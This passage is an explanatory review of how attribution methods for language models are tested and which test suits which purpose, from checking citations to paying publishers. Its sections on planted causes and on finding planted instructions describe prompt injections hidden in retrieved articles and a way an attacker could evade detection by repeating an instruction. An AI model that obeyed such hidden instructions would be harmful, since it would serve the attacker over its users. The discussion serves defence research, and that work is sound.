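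To find out, someone could remove the highly ranked sentences without reflexive pronouns, retrain the model, and compare the result with that of removing the same number of random sentences. If accuracy on reflexives fell further than with random removal, those sentences had influenced the model. The comparison would need several training runs, because chance differences between runs can be large and Sindlinger and colleagues used only one random seed.

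## How each notion sets its own test

BM25 and TrackStar each did best on one of Chang and colleagues' two tests, because the tests measure different things. Similarly, when researchers compare methods for attributing outputs to sources in the context, the test they choose determines which kind of importance they measure.

| Kind of importance | What a high score should mean | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
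| Contribution | The output would change without the source | Remove sources and measure the change |
| Support | The source backs the answer | Ask people or an entailment model |
| Sensitivity | The output responds to a slight change in the source | Shift the source's embeddings slightly and measure the change |
| Plausibility | People find the attribution convincing | Compare it with what people highlight |

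Attention weights and similarity scores have no row of their own because they are measurements, which need a test of this kind only when someone uses them as evidence of something else. Someone who takes a large attention weight as a sign of contribution should remove the source and see whether the output changes. Someone who takes similarity as a sign of support should check whether the source backs the answer.

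### Tests of contribution

Cohen-Wang and colleagues define two tests. The top-k log-probability drop removes the k sources with the highest scores and measures how much less probable the original response becomes:

$$\text{Top-}k\text{-drop}(\tau) = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid \text{ABLATE}(C, v_{\text{top-}k}), Q)$$

Here τ is the attribution method and v_top-k is the list that excludes the k sources τ scores highest. If removing one method's top k sources causes a larger drop than removing another's, the first method has found sources that matter more in the contributive sense. The test does not use the size of the scores or the order of the sources below the top k.

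The linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses all the scores. A program draws m random ablations and records the probability f(v) of the original response under each. It then predicts the effect of each ablation by adding up the scores of the sources that remain, and checks whether the predictions put the ablations in the right order:

$$\text{LDS}(\tau) = \rho\big(\{f(v_1), \ldots, f(v_m)\},\ \{\hat{f}(v_1), \ldots, \hat{f}(v_m)\}\big), \qquad \hat{f}(v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \tau_i v_i$$

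Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are the same, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Multiplying every score by ten would leave the LDS unchanged, so a high LDS doesn't show that the scores have the right size.

Researchers who study text classifiers often use another pair of tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, from a 2020 benchmark called ERASER by DeYoung and colleagues. Delaunay writes them as follows, where p(x) is the probability of the model's answer given the text x, and K is a set of values for k:

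$$\text{Comp} = \frac{1}{|K|} \sum_{k \in K} \left[ p(x) - p(x \text{ without top } k) \right], \qquad \text{Suff} = \frac{1}{|K|} \sum_{k \in K} \left[ p(x) - p(\text{top } k \text{ only}) \right]$$

Comprehensiveness is close to the top-k drop, but it uses probabilities instead of their logarithms and averages over several values of k. In Delaunay's tests these were 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the words. A good method should have high comprehensiveness. It should also have low sufficiency, because the answer should stay probable when the model sees only the important words. Sufficiency can be negative. With three of the methods, the model was more confident when it saw only the selected words from Delaunay's synthetic notes about emergency patients than when it saw the whole note, apparently because the notes also contained neutral and distracting sentences.

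All these tests can give the model inputs unlike its training data. Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) in 2019 to address this problem. ROAR removes the highest-ranked inputs from the data, retrains the model, and then measures how much accuracy it loses. The result therefore describes the retrained model rather than the original.

### A reversal with five sources

The museum example shows how much a test's result depends on its details. Leave-one-out scores the five sources 0, 0, 0, 1 and 0, and the Shapley value scores them 2, 2, 2, 1 and 0. With k = 1, leave-one-out does better. It ranks Source 4, the style instruction, first, and removing that source lowers the logit by 1. The Shapley value ranks the three statements of the closing time equally at the top, and removing any one of them changes nothing because the other two remain.

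With k = 3, the top three sources by Shapley value are the three that state the closing time, and removing them lowers the logit by 6. The top three by leave-one-out are Source 4 and two of the sources that tie at zero. Removing these always leaves at least one source that states the closing time, so the logit again falls by only 1. The Shapley value now does better on this test, although neither method's scores have changed.

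Keeping only the top sources, as the sufficiency test does, gives the opposite winner each time:

| Test | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after removing the top source | 1 | 0 | Leave-one-out |
| Loss after removing the top three | 1 | 6 | Shapley value |
| Loss when only the top source remains | 6 | 1 | Shapley value |
| Loss when only the top three remain | 0 | 1 | Leave-one-out |

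The Shapley value ranks Source 1 first, and this choice does well when only one source is kept because Source 1 alone is enough to give the closing time. Leave-one-out's top three sources include the style instruction and at least one statement of the closing time, which are all that is needed.

No ranking could do best on both removal tests, because the best single source to remove is Source 4 and the best three are Sources 1 to 3. A ranking that starts with Source 4 has only two other sources in its top three, so removing those three leaves at least one copy of the closing time in the context. The drop averaged over k = 1 to 5, with ties broken at random, is 2.5 for leave-one-out and 4 for the Shapley value. The Shapley value has the higher average, but the average doesn't show that leave-one-out is better for small k.

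The LDS gives yet another result. Over all 32 possible ablations, the summed leave-one-out scores have a rank correlation of 0.74 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for the summed Shapley values. The unpenalised linear fit also gets 0.58, because it ranks the contexts in the same order as the Shapley value. Of the 32 contexts, 28 contain at least one statement of the closing time, and among those only Source 4 makes a difference. The Shapley value wrongly predicts that a context with three statements will do better than a context with one. Leave-one-out gives the statements scores of zero, which causes errors only in comparisons involving the four contexts that contain no statement.

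A researcher could therefore report either method as better using only standard tests of contribution. Reporting results for several values of k together with the LDS would at least show the disagreement.

### Tests of support

A test of support needs a judge who decides whether a source backs a statement. Worledge and colleagues describe three measures that rest on such judgments:

- Precision is the share of the citations that are valid.
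- Coverage is the share of the statements with at least one valid citation.
- Attribution recall is the share of all the supporting sources that the system cites.

Some researchers use "recall" for coverage, which can be confused with attribution recall. Suppose a system cites Sources 1 and 5 for the museum's closing time. Only Source 1 supports the answer, so precision is one half. Coverage is complete because the only statement has a valid citation. Attribution recall is one third because the system left out Sources 2 and 3, which also support the answer. A reader checking the closing time doesn't need those two sources. But Worledge and colleagues give the example of a claim about how well a drug works, where a reader may need every relevant study.

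By these measures, the Shapley value's top three sources in the museum example score perfectly. Leave-one-out did best on the removal test with k = 1, but its top-ranked source has a precision of zero because it is an instruction about style, which can't support a claim about the closing time.

The judges may be people or an entailment model, and Worledge and colleagues list studies of both kinds. In a study of search engines that write their own answers, people assessed coverage and precision. ALCE, a benchmark for answers with citations, uses an entailment model. Another automatic evaluation sorts citations into three groups by whether the source supports the statement, contradicts it or has too little information to decide. Source 5 would fall into the last group, whereas a page that gave 8 pm would contradict the answer. A simple count of valid citations treats these two errors as equally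 bad.

An automatic judge can be wrong, so Worledge and colleagues recommend checking one evaluator against another. The entailment checkers that Abbas and colleagues tested often missed altered dates, so a benchmark that relied on those checkers would miss them too.

### Agreement with people

Researchers often test plausibility by asking people to highlight the words that justify an answer, then counting how many of those words a method finds. Delaunay did this with e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model has to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair, three annotators have marked the words that explain the correct label. If at least two annotators marked the same g words, the test measures what share of the method's g highest-scored words people had marked.

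The table gives the results for the 0.8-billion-parameter model described earlier. LIME fits a linear surrogate model to random ablations, giving more weight to those closest to the original text.

| Method | Agreement with human highlights | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.591 | 0.591 |
| LIME | 0.575 | 0.663 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.565 | 0.658 |
| Kernel SHAP on logits | 0.565 | 0.664 |
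| Random order | 0.216 | 0.195 |

Leave-one-out agreed best with people and had the lowest comprehensiveness of the four methods. Its two figures are equal by coincidence. Delaunay suggests that deleting one key word often changes the prediction directly, while Shapley methods spread the credit over all the words that occur together. Leave-one-out's lead in agreement is only 0.026, measured on at most 100 inputs, so it may be due to chance. The agreement test also used only inputs the model had classified correctly.

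That restriction makes sense for a test of plausibility, since the annotators were explaining the correct label. It also illustrates Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to using human labels to test faithfulness. When the model is wrong, the annotators were explaining an answer it didn't give.

### ContextCite's benchmark

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with four baselines in 2024. They used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets:

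- TyDi QA asks questions about a whole Wikipedia article, with 166 sentences on average.
- HotpotQA has contexts of 42 sentences on average.
- CNN DailyMail provides news articles to summarise, with 32 sentences on average.

Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini wrote the responses. The program split each response into sentences, scored the sources for each sentence separately, and averaged the results. The researchers measured the LDS and the top-k drop for k = 1, 3 and 5.

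The baselines were leave-one-out, average attention, the gradient norm, and the similarity between each source and the statement. ContextCite matched or outperformed all four with only 32 ablations, and more ablations could improve it. Attention came close to ContextCite with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues conclude that it is not consistently reliable for attribution.

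In this comparison, no method can beat leave-one-out when k = 1, because leave-one-out measures the drop for every source and picks the source with the largest. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore call it an "oracle" for that case. When k = 3 or 5, another method can beat it, as happens in the museum example.

ContextCite again came first in a wider set of tests, in which the researchers added a third model, Mistral-7B, a dataset of web searches, MS MARCO, and two more attribution methods, attention rollout and gradient times input. It also came first in a smaller test with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Its LDS was lower when the researchers used single words as sources. They suggest that a linear model fits less well in this case because a statement may depend on many words at once, and words depend on one another more than sentences do.

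They also replaced ContextCite's equal weighting of ablations with the weights of Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. Removing the sources selected this way caused smaller drops, particularly when there were few ablations. Because this comparison used estimates from a limited number of runs, it doesn't show that exact Shapley values would select worse sources.

The benchmark is good evidence that attention, gradient norms and similarity predict the effect of removing a source poorly, or at least less well than ContextCite does. It does not show that they would fail tests suited to what they measure. A gradient norm measures the response to a slight change, which the benchmark did not include. The benchmark also did not measure whether the sources most similar to a statement supported it, and a test of support could rank the methods quite differently. Qi and colleagues' MIRAGE, which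 ranks context words by a gradient norm, matched people's judgments of support about as often as a large entailment checker did.

### The comparison of July 2026

Two years later, in a study of what models already know, Trinh and colleagues compared ContextCite with AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley on the same three datasets. TracLLM repeatedly divides the context in half and keeps the parts with the highest scores.

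ContextCite had the highest LDS in every case, between 0.77 and 0.97 across the three datasets and three models. But it did not always find the most important single source. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. The drop is the fall in log-probability after removing the highest-scored source.

| Method | LDS, TyDi QA | LDS, HotpotQA | LDS, CNN DailyMail | Drop, TyDi QA | Drop, HotpotQA | Drop, CNN DailyMail |
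|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 61.7 | 45.2 | 51.9 |
| AttriBoT | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 99.8 | 92.2 | 104.9 |
| TracLLM | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 50.2 | 88.7 | 87.2 |
| TokenShapley | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 49.8 | 3.5 | 13.0 |

AttriBoT's first choice caused a much larger drop than ContextCite's on all three datasets, although its LDS was slightly lower. One would expect this from a method that estimates the effect of removing a single source. With Llama 3 8B, however, AttriBoT's first choice lowered the log-probability less than ContextCite's did, by 38.9 versus 64.2 on TyDi QA and by 23.3 versus 41.7 on HotpotQA. Exact leave-one-out scores would always pick the source whose removal causes the largest drop, so AttriBoT's approximation must have missed that source in many cases.

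Trinh and colleagues find that the LDS and the drops mostly rank the methods similarly. One exception is Qwen3-8B on TyDi QA, where removing TokenShapley's top five sources caused a drop of 140.3, compared with 120.0 for ContextCite's, even though TokenShapley's LDS was far lower. This may be because the random ablations in the LDS remove many sources at once, while the top-k test removes a few from an otherwise complete context. A surrogate model can accurately predict the effect of removing many sources and still miss a source that matters when only a few are removed.

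The researchers then used measures based on correct answers instead of probabilities. They start from a model's accuracy A under four conditions: with the full context, without any context, with only the top k passages, and with the top k passages removed. Two ratios follow:

$$\text{Utility} = \frac{A_{\text{top-}k\text{ only}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{Removal impact} = \frac{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{top-}k\text{ removed}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{none}}}$$

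Utility measures whether the selected passages are sufficient, and removal impact measures whether they are necessary. The base-model context attribution score (BCS) is the geometric mean of the two. Suppose accuracy is 40 per cent without context, 80 per cent with all of it, 70 per cent with only the top three passages, and 60 per cent with those three removed. The full context adds 40 points. The top three passages alone add 30, so utility is 30/40, or 0.75. Removing them loses 20, so removal impact is 20/40, or 0.5. The BCS is about 0.61.

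The last part is consistency (CAC), the agreement between a method's rankings before and after fine-tuning has taught the model some of the passages. The attribution preservation score (APS) combines it with the BCS in a harmonic mean:

$$\text{APS} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{BCS} \cdot \text{CAC}}{\text{BCS} + \text{CAC}}$$

With a consistency of 0.4, the method in the invented example would have an APS of 0.48. The next table gives the actual results for Qwen3-8B with k = 3.

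| Method | Utility | Removal impact | BCS | Consistency | APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| AttriBoT | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| TracLLM | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| TokenShapley | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

TokenShapley has the lowest LDS of the four methods but the highest APS. Trinh and colleagues take such changes in ranking as evidence that probability-based tests miss part of what makes an attribution good.

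The change could also be due to a difference in datasets. These scores come from the multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity that the researchers built for their fine-tuning experiment, while the previous table covers three other datasets. The methods may perform differently on six passages about cybersecurity than on the sentences of a Wikipedia article. To find out, someone would have to compute the LDS and the drops on the cybersecurity questions too.

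TokenShapley's lead is also small and depends on k. With k = 1, it had the lowest APS of the four, at 0.35, and TracLLM had the highest, at 0.44. Averaged over all models and values of k, TracLLM came first. The ratios can also be erratic. With Llama 3 8B, TokenShapley's utility was 0.59 for its top two passages but 0.30 when the third was added. The third passage may have misled the model, or the drop may be noise. The ratios divide by the accuracy gained from the context, so when that gain is small, a few questions can change them considerably.

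TokenShapley leads only because of consistency. On the BCS alone, TracLLM is ahead by 0.65 to 0.53. The APS penalises a removal score for changing when the model learns a fact in training, even though an accurate removal score has to change.

### Is a removal test circular?

Trinh and colleagues object that tests based on probability favour methods that are also based on probability. The single-source drop is almost the quantity that AttriBoT estimates, and the LDS measures how well scores predict the effects of random ablations, which ContextCite's surrogate model is trained to predict. On this view, the 2024 benchmark mainly showed that a method can learn to predict the effects of removals when trained to do so.

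The objection is fully justified for exact leave-one-out with k = 1, because the method and the test are then the same calculation, so a perfect result is guaranteed and uninformative. ContextCite's LDS is different because the surrogate model learns from some ablations and can be tested on others it hasn't seen. The surrogate could therefore fail the test, and its LDS is lower with single words.

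A more basic defence is that a contributive score predicts what would happen without a source, and the natural way to check a prediction is to see whether it comes true. Worledge and colleagues observe that any test of correctness needs some standard of truth, and report that researchers have checked contributive scores for training examples by retraining the model without those examples. If "contributed" means that removing the source would change the output, then the effect of removal determines whether the score is right. A test based on human highlights would avoid the circularity only by measuring something else.

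The defence covers only claims about removal. A high LDS shows that the scores predict the effects of ablations, not that the highest-scored sources support the answer. The defence also doesn't protect against errors that the method and the test share. For example, deleting a sentence can leave an unclear "It" behind, and random ablations almost never remove all ten repeated sources together. Researchers can reduce this risk by fitting the scores with one kind of removal and testing them with another, such as deleting text for the fit and blocking attention for the test.

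Utility and removal impact, which Trinh and colleagues propose, also come from running the model with some passages removed. They count correct answers instead of measuring probabilities, which makes them less sensitive to wording, but they still favour methods that resemble them. TracLLM scores part of the context by what it adds on its own and by what its removal takes away, doubles the second score, and uses the larger of the two. The BCS combines the same two ideas, and TracLLM had the highest BCS in seven of the nine combinations of model and k.

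Tests of support can be circular in the same way. A system that uses an entailment model to select its citations will score well if the same model judges them, even when that model is wrong.

### Planted causes

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by planting a cause and checking whether a method finds it. Worledge and colleagues note that researchers working on training data have deliberately mislabelled some examples and counted how many a method identified. To test attribution to the context, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in a document to change the model's response.

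One handwritten attack used by Cohen-Wang and colleagues sat in an article about the Transformers comic books. It instructed the model to begin its answer with "Attention is all you" and to mention the transformer architecture. Other attacks were character strings that a program had optimised to make the model refuse a request or obey a hidden message. The researchers report that ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95 per cent of the time, but the rate varied by model and type of attack. It was 90 per cent for handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini, 85 per cent for optimised attacks on the same model, and 99 per cent (90 out of 91) for optimised attacks on Llama-3-8B. The two Phi-3-mini sets contained only about twenty cases each.

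Some of the misses may not be attribution errors. In one case, the planted sentence was an instruction to talk about 10-ball, a form of pool, in an answer about a Japanese player. The model added a false reference to 10-ball but took most of its answer from the rest of the article. ContextCite ranked the planted sentence among the top three but not first, which may be correct if other sentences had more effect on the response as a whole.

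Delaunay planted causes that were deliberately redundant. It instructed a model to classify a routine medical note as an emergency if the note contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". These words have no medical meaning, so only the rule gives the model a reason to react to them. The table shows the average share of the code words that each method ranked at the top, counting only cases where the model followed the rule.

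| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Either of two words is enough | 0.714 | 0.893 | 1.000 |
| Any of three words is enough | 0.643 | 0.571 | 1.000 |
| Both of two words are necessary | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 |

Leave-one-out did well until the causes became redundant. When either of two words was enough, deleting one left the probability of an emergency at 0.97 or higher. The three-word result is even weaker than it looks, because a random order scored 0.405. These real models show the pattern that the museum formulas predict.

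The planted words also give some independent evidence for removal tests. With three redundant words, comprehensiveness was 0.618 for Kernel SHAP and 0.444 for leave-one-out, so the method that had found the known causes scored higher. The test separated the two methods because it removed several words together. Removing only one word would have shown almost no difference between them.

The result of a planted test still depends on what the researchers plant. If someone added Source 4 to the museum's context to change the wording, leave-one-out would rank it first and the Shapley value would rank it fourth. If someone planted three false closing times, the Shapley value would identify all three and leave-one-out would score each one zero. A method can also pass the test without showing how the causes combine. The Shapley value divides the credit equally between two code words whether either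 is enough or both are necessary, and it passes in both cases.

Researchers also have to confirm that the planted cause worked. The smallest of Delaunay's models followed only about a third of the rules, and where it ignored a rule, a method that gave the code word a low score may have been right. One series of attacks by Cohen-Wang and colleagues succeeded in 2 per cent of attempts. Even when a model refuses as the attacker intended, it may have done so for another reason. With the article about Tupper Lake, the model also refused without the planted string. To rule this out, researchers have to run the model without the planted text, which is itself a removal test.

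## Which notion serves which purpose

The right test depends on what someone wants to do with the scores. Worledge and colleagues sort the common uses of attribution by the kind each one needs:

| Kind needed | Uses |
|---|---|
| Support | Answering questions with citations; fact-checking |
| Contribution | Paying authors; deleting personal data on request; detecting bias in a model |
| Both | Debugging a model; auditing it for memorised text; drafting documents; assisting people with decisions |

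The contributive uses in the table concern training data. When the sources are documents in the context, some uses need a different kind of attribution from the one listed there.

### Checking an answer

A reader checking whether the museum really closes at nine needs a trustworthy page that gives the closing time, whether or not the model used it. Worledge and colleagues therefore assign question answering and fact-checking to support. They add that a few good sources are enough, and that missing support is informative in fact-checking because it means either that the statement is false or that the collection of sources doesn't cover it.

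Support alone can't distinguish these two cases, but looking at causes can help. If the museum model answered "eight" because it misread the time of last admission, ablation would lead a reader to the misread page. Cohen-Wang and colleagues built a check on this idea, reasoning that a statement is less likely to be accurate if the sources that caused it don't support it:

1. Llama-3-8B answers a question from its context in a word or short phrase.
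2. ContextCite ranks the sources, using 256 ablations.
3. The model merges the question and the answer into one statement, such as "The capital of France is Paris."
4. The model sees only the k highest-ranked sources and has to say whether the statement follows from them. The probability it gives to "yes" is the verification score.

The check was tested on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions. The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher verification score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so an AUC of 0.5 is chance level. The table gives the change in AUC compared with showing the model the whole context. The last two columns are from a separate experiment on shortening the context.

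| Sources kept | AUC, HotpotQA | AUC, Natural Questions | Answer F1, HotpotQA | Answer F1, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5.0% | – | −1.3% | – |
| 2 | +3.3% | – | +2.7% | – |
| 4 | +1.4% | +2.5% | +3.1% | −0.4% |
| 8 | +1.5% | +4.8% | +1.3% | +0.6% |
| 16 | +1.2% | +3.3% | 0.0% | +1.2% |
| 32 | – | +1.4% | – | +1.3% |
| 64 | – | +1.2% | – | +0.6% |
| 128 | – | −0.4% | – | −0.1% |

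The check improved in all but one case, but its AUC was still about 0.56 to 0.66 on HotpotQA and 0.66 to 0.74 on Natural Questions. A low verification score is therefore only a weak warning.

The experiment also doesn't show that the sources have to be causes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared the highest-ranked sources only with the whole context, and any short selection may be easier to check. It would have been useful to compare them with the same number of sentences selected by similarity to the statement.

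The HotpotQA result is also a little odd, because the questions require facts from several articles, yet the check worked best when the program kept only one source. For this dataset, that meant keeping the whole article that contained the top-ranked sentence. The check may have measured whether the answer was plausible rather than whether it followed from the text. Since the same model wrote the answer, it may also have answered "yes" to claims it already treated as true.

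The check can also err in the opposite direction by flagging a true answer. This happens when the model answers from knowledge stored in its weights and the highest-ranked sources are irrelevant. A reader should therefore look for support in the rest of the context before rejecting the answer. If another source supports it, the answer is probably correct, although the model may not have used that source.

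### Shortening the context

Models often misread facts in long contexts, so an engineer may want to remove the irrelevant parts and ask again. In their second experiment, Cohen-Wang and colleagues had the model answer from the whole context, then answer again from only the sources that ContextCite ranked highest for the first answer. The F1 score against the reference answers rose by up to 3.1 per cent on HotpotQA and 1.3 per cent on Natural Questions. The gains on Natural Questions are so small that they could be partly due to chance.

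Keeping only one article gave the best verification score on HotpotQA but made the answers worse, as measured by F1, presumably because the model lacked a fact from another article.

The sources behind a wrong answer can help the model find the right one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of mistake. If the museum model used a page about the library, shortening the context would keep that page and might delete the museum's. But if the model used the right page and was distracted by Saturday's hours on another one, removing those hours could correct the answer.

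The engineer wants to find the sources that lead to a correct answer. Nobody knows the correct answer in advance, so the method substitutes the sources that contributed to the model's first answer.

The substitute can fail, as it did in the cybersecurity test by Trinh and colleagues. Given only the top three of six passages, Qwen3-8B kept only part of the accuracy it gained from the full context, whichever of the four methods ranked them. One reason may be that the researchers chose all six passages for their relevance to the question, which left few distractions to remove.

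As in the pandas example, a program that keeps only high-scoring sources may also discard evidence for something the model already knows. If the engineer stores the shortened context and later gives it to a model without that knowledge, the answer may be worse. It would be safer to keep every source that contributed to the answer or supports it.

This way of shortening a context doesn't save computation on a single question. The experiment used 256 ablations per answer, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that even with 32 ablations, attribution takes 32 times as much computation as generating the response, although the ablations can run in parallel.

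### Finding planted instructions

An attacker can hide instructions in a page that a search tool later retrieves. Contribution rather than support is the right notion for finding them, because the attack works by changing the output. A support check may miss an instruction to say that a museum has closed for good, because the instruction is not evidence that it has. The check does worse if the attacker plants a false statement instead, because the statement fully supports the false answer and the check would present it as a good citation.

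In the tests described earlier, ContextCite ranked the planted text first in more than 95 per cent of cases overall, though less often for attacks on Phi-3-mini. Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose that a person inspect the few highest-ranked sources. The top three sources included the planted text in every handwritten attack on Phi-3-mini and every optimised attack on Llama-3-8B, but not in 15 per cent of the optimised attacks on Phi-3-mini. Some of those attacks only partly worked. In one, the attacker's text was meant to make the model refuse to summarise an article, but the model instead wrote a Python program to summarise it.

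Every context in these tests contained planted text. A context without planted text also has a highest-ranked source, so the ranking doesn't show whether there was an attack. Somebody has to read the source and recognise it as an instruction. The method is therefore more useful for investigating a strange response than for detecting attacks.

An attacker could also hide an instruction by repeating it many times. If each copy alone is enough to change the output, a linear fit like ContextCite's gives each one very little weight, as it does with repeated statements of the closing time.

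Wang and colleagues published TracLLM in 2025 for tracing outputs in long contexts. It should be harder to evade in this way because it also considers what a part of the context adds on its own, and a single copy of the instruction would then have its full effect. Grouping sources with nearly identical text before the ablations would also help, at least until attackers learned to reword their copies.

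### Paying authors

Publishers lose visitors when a search engine answers questions directly. Patel and colleagues cite an estimate by the marketing agency Seer Interactive that, as of September 2025, click-through rates to ordinary search results were 62 per cent lower when Google showed an AI Overview. A search company could compensate publishers for their part in its answers, but many pages contain the same facts, so the company would have to decide how to divide the credit.

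Suppose the model answers that the museum closes at nine on Fridays and that admission costs 12 euros. Publishers A and B both give the closing time, and only publisher C gives the price. If each fact is worth half the payment, leave-one-out gives C half and gives A and B nothing, because either can replace the other. This leaves half the payment unassigned. The Shapley value gives A and B a quarter each and C half.

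The full Shapley calculation that Patel and colleagues use for comparison has the search model write a new answer from each subset of the sources (64 subsets for six sources) and another model grade it. Their own method, MaxShapley, avoids this by using a language model's scores for how well each source supports each key point of the answer. If v_ij is the score of source i for key point j, a set of sources I has the value

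$$U(I) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max_{i \in I} v_{ij}$$

where n is the number of key points and w_j is the weight of key point j. Each key point counts only the source that supports it best, so a second page with the closing time adds nothing to the total. Because the value is a sum, the program can divide the credit for one key point at a time. For m sources this requires sorting m scores per key point, with no further use of a language model. The experiments gave all the key points equal weight.

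Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on 295 questions, each with six sources, from HotpotQA, MuSiQue (another set of questions that require combining facts) and MS MARCO. Two people had agreed on which sources were relevant. The researchers compared these with an equal number of the method's highest-scored sources, dividing the number of sources in both sets by the number in either. With GPT-4.1 nano as the scoring model, MaxShapley reached 0.88 on MuSiQue, where 1 is perfect, and used 5.4 per cent of the tokens that the full calculation needed. Kernel SHAP needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar quality.

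MaxShapley's rankings also correlated strongly, on the researchers' scale, with those of the full calculation on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, but only moderately on MS MARCO, whose sources sometimes confused even people. The full calculation is itself an unreliable standard. In one case, the model that graded the answers gave average scores of 0.3 and 1.0 to two answers with the same meaning. On HotpotQA and MS MARCO, MaxShapley agreed more closely with the human labels than the full calculation did, even though the grader in the full calculation had seen the reference answers.

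The full calculation measures how the quality of the answer changes without a source, which is a kind of contribution, whereas MaxShapley measures support. The agreement between their results suggests that contribution and support often coincide on questions like these, but they can differ when the model already knows a fact. If the model answers just as well without any sources, the full calculation has no improvement to divide among them, while MaxShapley still credits every page that states the fact.

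Support may have an advantage over ablation as a basis for paying publishers. If payment depended on ablation, a publisher would earn less once the developer had trained the model on the publisher's pages. Training would not change a payment based on support, which would reward pages that let readers check the answer. But publishers would also be paid for pages the model ignored, and a company might reasonably object to that.

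MaxShapley also has the practical advantage of needing only the question, the sources and the answer, so an outside auditor could compute the payments without access to the search model. ContextCite needs the probabilities the model assigns to its response.

Splitting the credit equally also creates an incentive to copy. If publisher A puts the closing time on a second site that counts as a separate source, three sources share that half of the payment. A's total rises from a quarter to a third, and B's falls from a quarter to a sixth. A company would have to detect such copies or treat all of a publisher's pages as one source. Independent confirmation, by contrast, adds no value under this formula. For future work, Patel and colleagues suggest a measure that rewards such confirmation.

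Payments could also depend on the order of the pages. In a test of 30 MuSiQue questions with an earlier scoring model, agreement with the human labels was 0.12 higher when the relevant sources came first than when the order was random. The researchers therefore shuffled the sources before each use of the scoring model. This keeps a source's position from giving it a systematic advantage, but each result still depends partly on chance.

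Worledge and colleagues call for contributive attribution when compensating authors whose work is in the training data. They want high recall, because leaving out a major contributor could have legal consequences. They also want consistency, so that repeating the calculation later gives the same payments. They report that influence estimates vary more for deeper models, which would make a single estimate a poor basis for a payment.

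### Legal and medical answers

Worledge and colleagues argue for providing both kinds of attribution with the example of a lawyer who uses a model to draft a rental contract. The lawyer needs supporting documents to check that the contract follows local law. These don't have to be in the training data and may come from a collection that is updated more often than the model. The lawyer may also want to know which training documents the draft borrows from, in case a clause comes from another state or country.

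The two kinds are useful at different stages. Suppose the draft asks for a deposit of three months' rent and the local limit is one month. Comparing the draft with the statute reveals the error but not its origin. If the lawyer had given the model several old contracts as templates, removing them one at a time could show which one introduced the clause. The lawyer could then leave out that template when drafting the next contract.

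Worledge and colleagues consider two medical uses of models, summarizing clinical notes and answering medical questions. The patient's notes must support a summary, since an unsupported diagnosis could be dangerous however the model arrived at it. If contributive attribution reveals that medically irrelevant training documents influenced the summary, the researchers recommend monitoring the model more closely and improving it. For medical questions, clinicians need citations to published evidence, while developers who want to correct a wrong answer need to find the training documents that contributed to it.

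Developers looking for the source of an error also need to know which documents support the answer. The experiments on training examples showed that influence methods often return documents unrelated to the answer's content, and Worledge and colleagues point out that removing such documents may not change what the model says. They recommend looking for documents that both influenced the answer and state the error. They also count a passage as memorised only if the output matches it exactly and the passage strongly influenced the output.

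Contribution is the main notion that matters for a request to delete someone's personal data. Worledge and colleagues suggest that finding no deleted document that still contributes to the model's outputs can indicate compliance, if the attribution method has high recall. This evidence is weaker when other pages repeat the same details, because each deleted document could have had almost no influence even before its removal, and the model could still output the details afterwards. A developer should therefore also test the model with questions about the person and check whether its answers contain the deleted information.

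Their case for providing both kinds is based on what lawyers, clinicians and developers would want to know rather than on an experiment. Researchers could test it by giving one group of lawyers drafts with only supporting citations and another group the same drafts with both kinds, then counting the errors each group finds and corrects. The second kind might help less than expected if many of the documents it identifies are irrelevant, because the lawyers would spend time reading them.
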